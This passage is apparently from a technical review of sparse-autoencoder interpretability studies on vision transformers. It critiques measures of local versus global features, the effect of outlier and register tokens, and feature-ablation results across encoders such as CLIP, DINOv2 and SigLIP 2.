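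The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) applies the same idea to a single feature:

1. Ro and colleagues find the five images that activate the feature most strongly.
2. They make the two shifted crops of each image.
3. They record the feature's activation on every shared patch, which gives two maps per image, and divide each map by its total so that it sums to one.
4. They calculate the earth mover's distance between the two maps, divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average the result over the five images.

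In ViT-B/16, the diagonal is 13√2, or 18.4 patches. If a feature's whole activation moves by six patches in every image, its CDS is 6/18.4, or 0.33. Most features fall in a peak at low scores. Ro and colleagues set the boundary above this peak, at 0.14, which corresponds to an average movement of 2.6 patches. They call features below the boundary local and those above it global.

Five images is a small sample for this purpose. A feature that stays still in four of them but moves 13 patches in the fifth has a CDS of 0.14, at the boundary. The five images with the strongest activations may also be unusual, because outlier tokens have long vectors and so can produce very large activations. If a feature normally responds to local content but occasionally fires on an outlier, those rare cases could determine its score.

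The score measures whether a feature's location is stable, not where its evidence comes from. An "Elsewhere" feature that covers the same grass in both crops would have a low CDS, even though it depends on the rabbit. A feature that marks one row of the grid would move by only one patch relative to the image's content, so it would score about 0.05 and count as local. Because step 3 divides by the total, a feature that loses 90% of its activation when the context changes still scores zero if the shape of its map stays the same.

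### Are the global features the ones on outlier tokens?

As a group, the global features respond much more strongly to outlier tokens than to ordinary ones. In ViT-B/16, their total activation averages 83.5 on an outlier token and 1.7 on an ordinary one. The total for the local features averages 10.4 on an outlier token and 31.5 on an ordinary one. In the version of CLIP ViT-L/14 with larger input images, however, the local features are also more active on outliers, averaging 89.3 there and 50.9 elsewhere.

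Most global features may have little to do with outliers. The supplement from Ro and colleagues reports an average of only 13 active features per outlier token in ViT-B/16, compared with 30 per token overall. So an average of at most about 13 features produce the high activation on an outlier, while the global group has more than 7,000. Some global features could have high scores simply because they fire weakly and irregularly, crossing the BatchTopK threshold on different patches in each crop. Counting the distinct features that ever fire on an outlier would settle whether most global features are related to outliers.

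In the Base-size DINOv2, the average outlier token has 7.3 active features. This low L0 is surprising because BatchTopK should give longer vectors more active features, other things being equal. Yet the autoencoder leaves only 2% of the variance in outlier tokens unexplained, compared with 10% across all tokens. Outlier vectors probably point in a few similar directions, so a few very strong features can reconstruct them.

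### Removing local or global features

Ro and colleagues also tested what each group of features contributes. They reconstructed the part of each patch vector that came from one group, subtracted it, and trained a linear model on what remained. Each cell of the table gives the results for the original vectors, the vectors without global features, and the vectors without local features, in that order. The segmentation task assigns a category to every pixel and is scored by average overlap, in percent. The depth task estimates each pixel's distance from the camera.

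| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.8 / 75.5 / 64.9 | 25.9 / 26.0 / 11.7 | 0.884 / 0.862 / 0.948 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 80.8 / 81.3 / 78.3 | 26.7 / 26.4 / 13.9 | 0.803 / 0.799 / 0.888 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 80.7 / 82.1 / 82.9 | 24.9 / 24.0 / 15.5 | 0.806 / 0.789 / 0.883 |
| DINOv2 Base | – | 25.3 / 26.1 / 15.5 | 0.750 / 0.754 / 0.840 |
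| DeiT-III Base | – | 26.5 / 26.3 / 8.4 | 0.844 / 0.839 / 1.061 |
| SigLIP 2 Base | – | 35.6 / 35.4 / 16.9 | 0.818 / 0.812 / 0.921 |

Removing local features reduces segmentation scores by 38% to 68% and worsens depth estimates in every encoder. Removing global features changes little. For the last three encoders, a chart of ImageNet accuracy at three model sizes shows that removing global features raises accuracy slightly, while removing local features lowers it, but by less in larger models.

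The comparison is unbalanced because local features account for about 95% of the total activation on ordinary patches in CLIP ViT-B/16. Removing that much activation would probably hurt segmentation whichever features it came from. A fairer control would remove randomly chosen features with the same total activation.

Both subtractions also leave the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the vector, so the 64.9% accuracy without local features does not come from global features alone. In the depth test, Ro and colleagues attached the unmodified class token to every patch, so information about the whole image remained available after they removed the global features.

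The finding that outlier tokens are unstable is more robust across encoders. The distances were 6.96 for outliers and 0.61 for other tokens in DINOv2, 5.97 and 0.38 in DeiT-III, and 7.18 and 3.75 in SigLIP 2.

### Registers and high-norm patches in DINOv2-small

Varma and colleagues instead propose that outliers are a "texture sink". They had a vision-language model describe the patches that most strongly activated each feature. Features from registers seemed to represent high-level concepts, while those from high-norm patches mostly represented texture and background.

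Varma and colleagues studied layer 8 of DINOv2-small, and Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in the small version. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, a share taken from the largest model. Any encoder has a top 2.37%, so these may be ordinary patches with slightly longer vectors. The labels also came from the patches where features fired. For a true outlier, that patch would show background whatever the token contained.

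The paper's claim that register and high-norm features fire slightly more often needs similar care. It is based on the longer upper tails of the frequency curves for these two dictionaries. The method section describes an L1 penalty, but the caption to the training results says that all the autoencoders used Top-K with six active features. If the caption is right, and each dictionary has the 2,048 features that the paper gives for its released autoencoders, the average feature fires on 0.29% of tokens in every dictionary. The longer tails would then mean that a few features fire very often while others fire less.

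The same position on the three curves can also correspond to very different per-image rates, because the frequencies have different denominators. Each image has 256 patches, four registers and an average of about six selected high-norm patches. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens can therefore appear in at most 4% of images in the register dictionary, about 6% in the high-norm dictionary and 100% in a dictionary for all patches.

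Varma and colleagues then switched off the five most active features and measured how much the encoder's final patch vectors changed. The vectors' similarity to the originals fell by 48.17% for register features and 0.31% for high-norm ones. Switching off the five least active register features lowered it almost as much, by 47.05%. If each token has only six active features and the least active five come from those six, the two sets share four features. If the least active five come from the whole dictionary, they were already inactive, and the drop must come from replacing registers with imperfect reconstructions.

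A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the second explanation. Replacing one register with its average value had almost no effect, but replacing two reduced similarity by about half. This shows that registers matter in this encoder, but not that particular register features do.

### How outliers change frequency counts

Suppose an encoder has 256 patches per image, about six of them outliers. A global feature for indoor scenes fires in 30% of images, on two outlier tokens each time. A local feature for bicycles fires in 2% of images and covers 30 patches each time. (The figures are invented, but six outliers is close to Darcet and colleagues' 2.37%.)

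| Feature | Per-patch rate | Per-image rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, on outlier tokens | 0.23% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Bicycles, on the bicycle | 0.23% | 2% | 11.7% |

Both features have the same per-patch rate, since that rate is the product of the other two. The global feature looks rare per patch because the encoder stores the information in only a few places, not because few images contain it. Low coverage does not show that a feature is global, because a feature for beaks would also have low coverage. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking whether the active patches have unusually large norms or move when the crop does.

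Ranking images by mean activation does not necessarily rank such features lower. One outlier patch with an activation of 80 raises an image's mean more than 30 ordinary patches with an activation of 1 do together. A feature's top five images may then be the ones with the strongest outliers, and their active patches may lie on blank walls.

Registers can change the counts even if the encoder represents the same information. If the indoor information moves from two outlier patches to two registers, its rate on patches falls from 0.23% to zero. Its per-image rate also falls to zero if the researcher counts only patches. A count over all 261 tokens would still give 0.23%. Frequencies from encoders with and without registers are therefore not directly comparable.

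Researchers could measure the effect by adding untrained registers to an existing encoder and running the same autoencoder before and after. Before comparing features, they would need to check that the autoencoder still reconstructs the altered tokens well. Features that stop firing on patches but start firing on the registers would be those that had depended on outliers.

### What an activation map can still show

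A map of a feature's active patches reliably shows where the feature's information is available to later layers, even if that information came from other patches. When Stevens and colleagues changed a classifier's prediction by suppressing a blue-feather feature, the result did not depend on the active patches containing the feathers. The share of images in which a feature fires also remains meaningful when the evidence lies outside the active patches, because it is still in the same image.

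In early layers, at least in CLIP ViT-L/14, where a patch feature fires is a good guide to where its evidence is. In late layers, most of the features that Han and colleagues inspected still fired near their evidence, so an activation map is a reasonable first guess but needs checking for each feature. An inactive patch may still have contributed to the activation, and the number of active patches may not match the size of the thing detected.

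The most direct check masks everything except the active patches in one copy of the image, and only the active patches in another. If the feature still fires on the first copy but not on the second, its evidence is probably local. An "Elsewhere" feature would not fire on the first copy, because the rabbit would be masked. The check needs only two more encoder passes per image. Masking creates unnatural images here too, so repeating the check with the hidden regions blurred or filled with plausible content would show whether the result depends on the blank squares.
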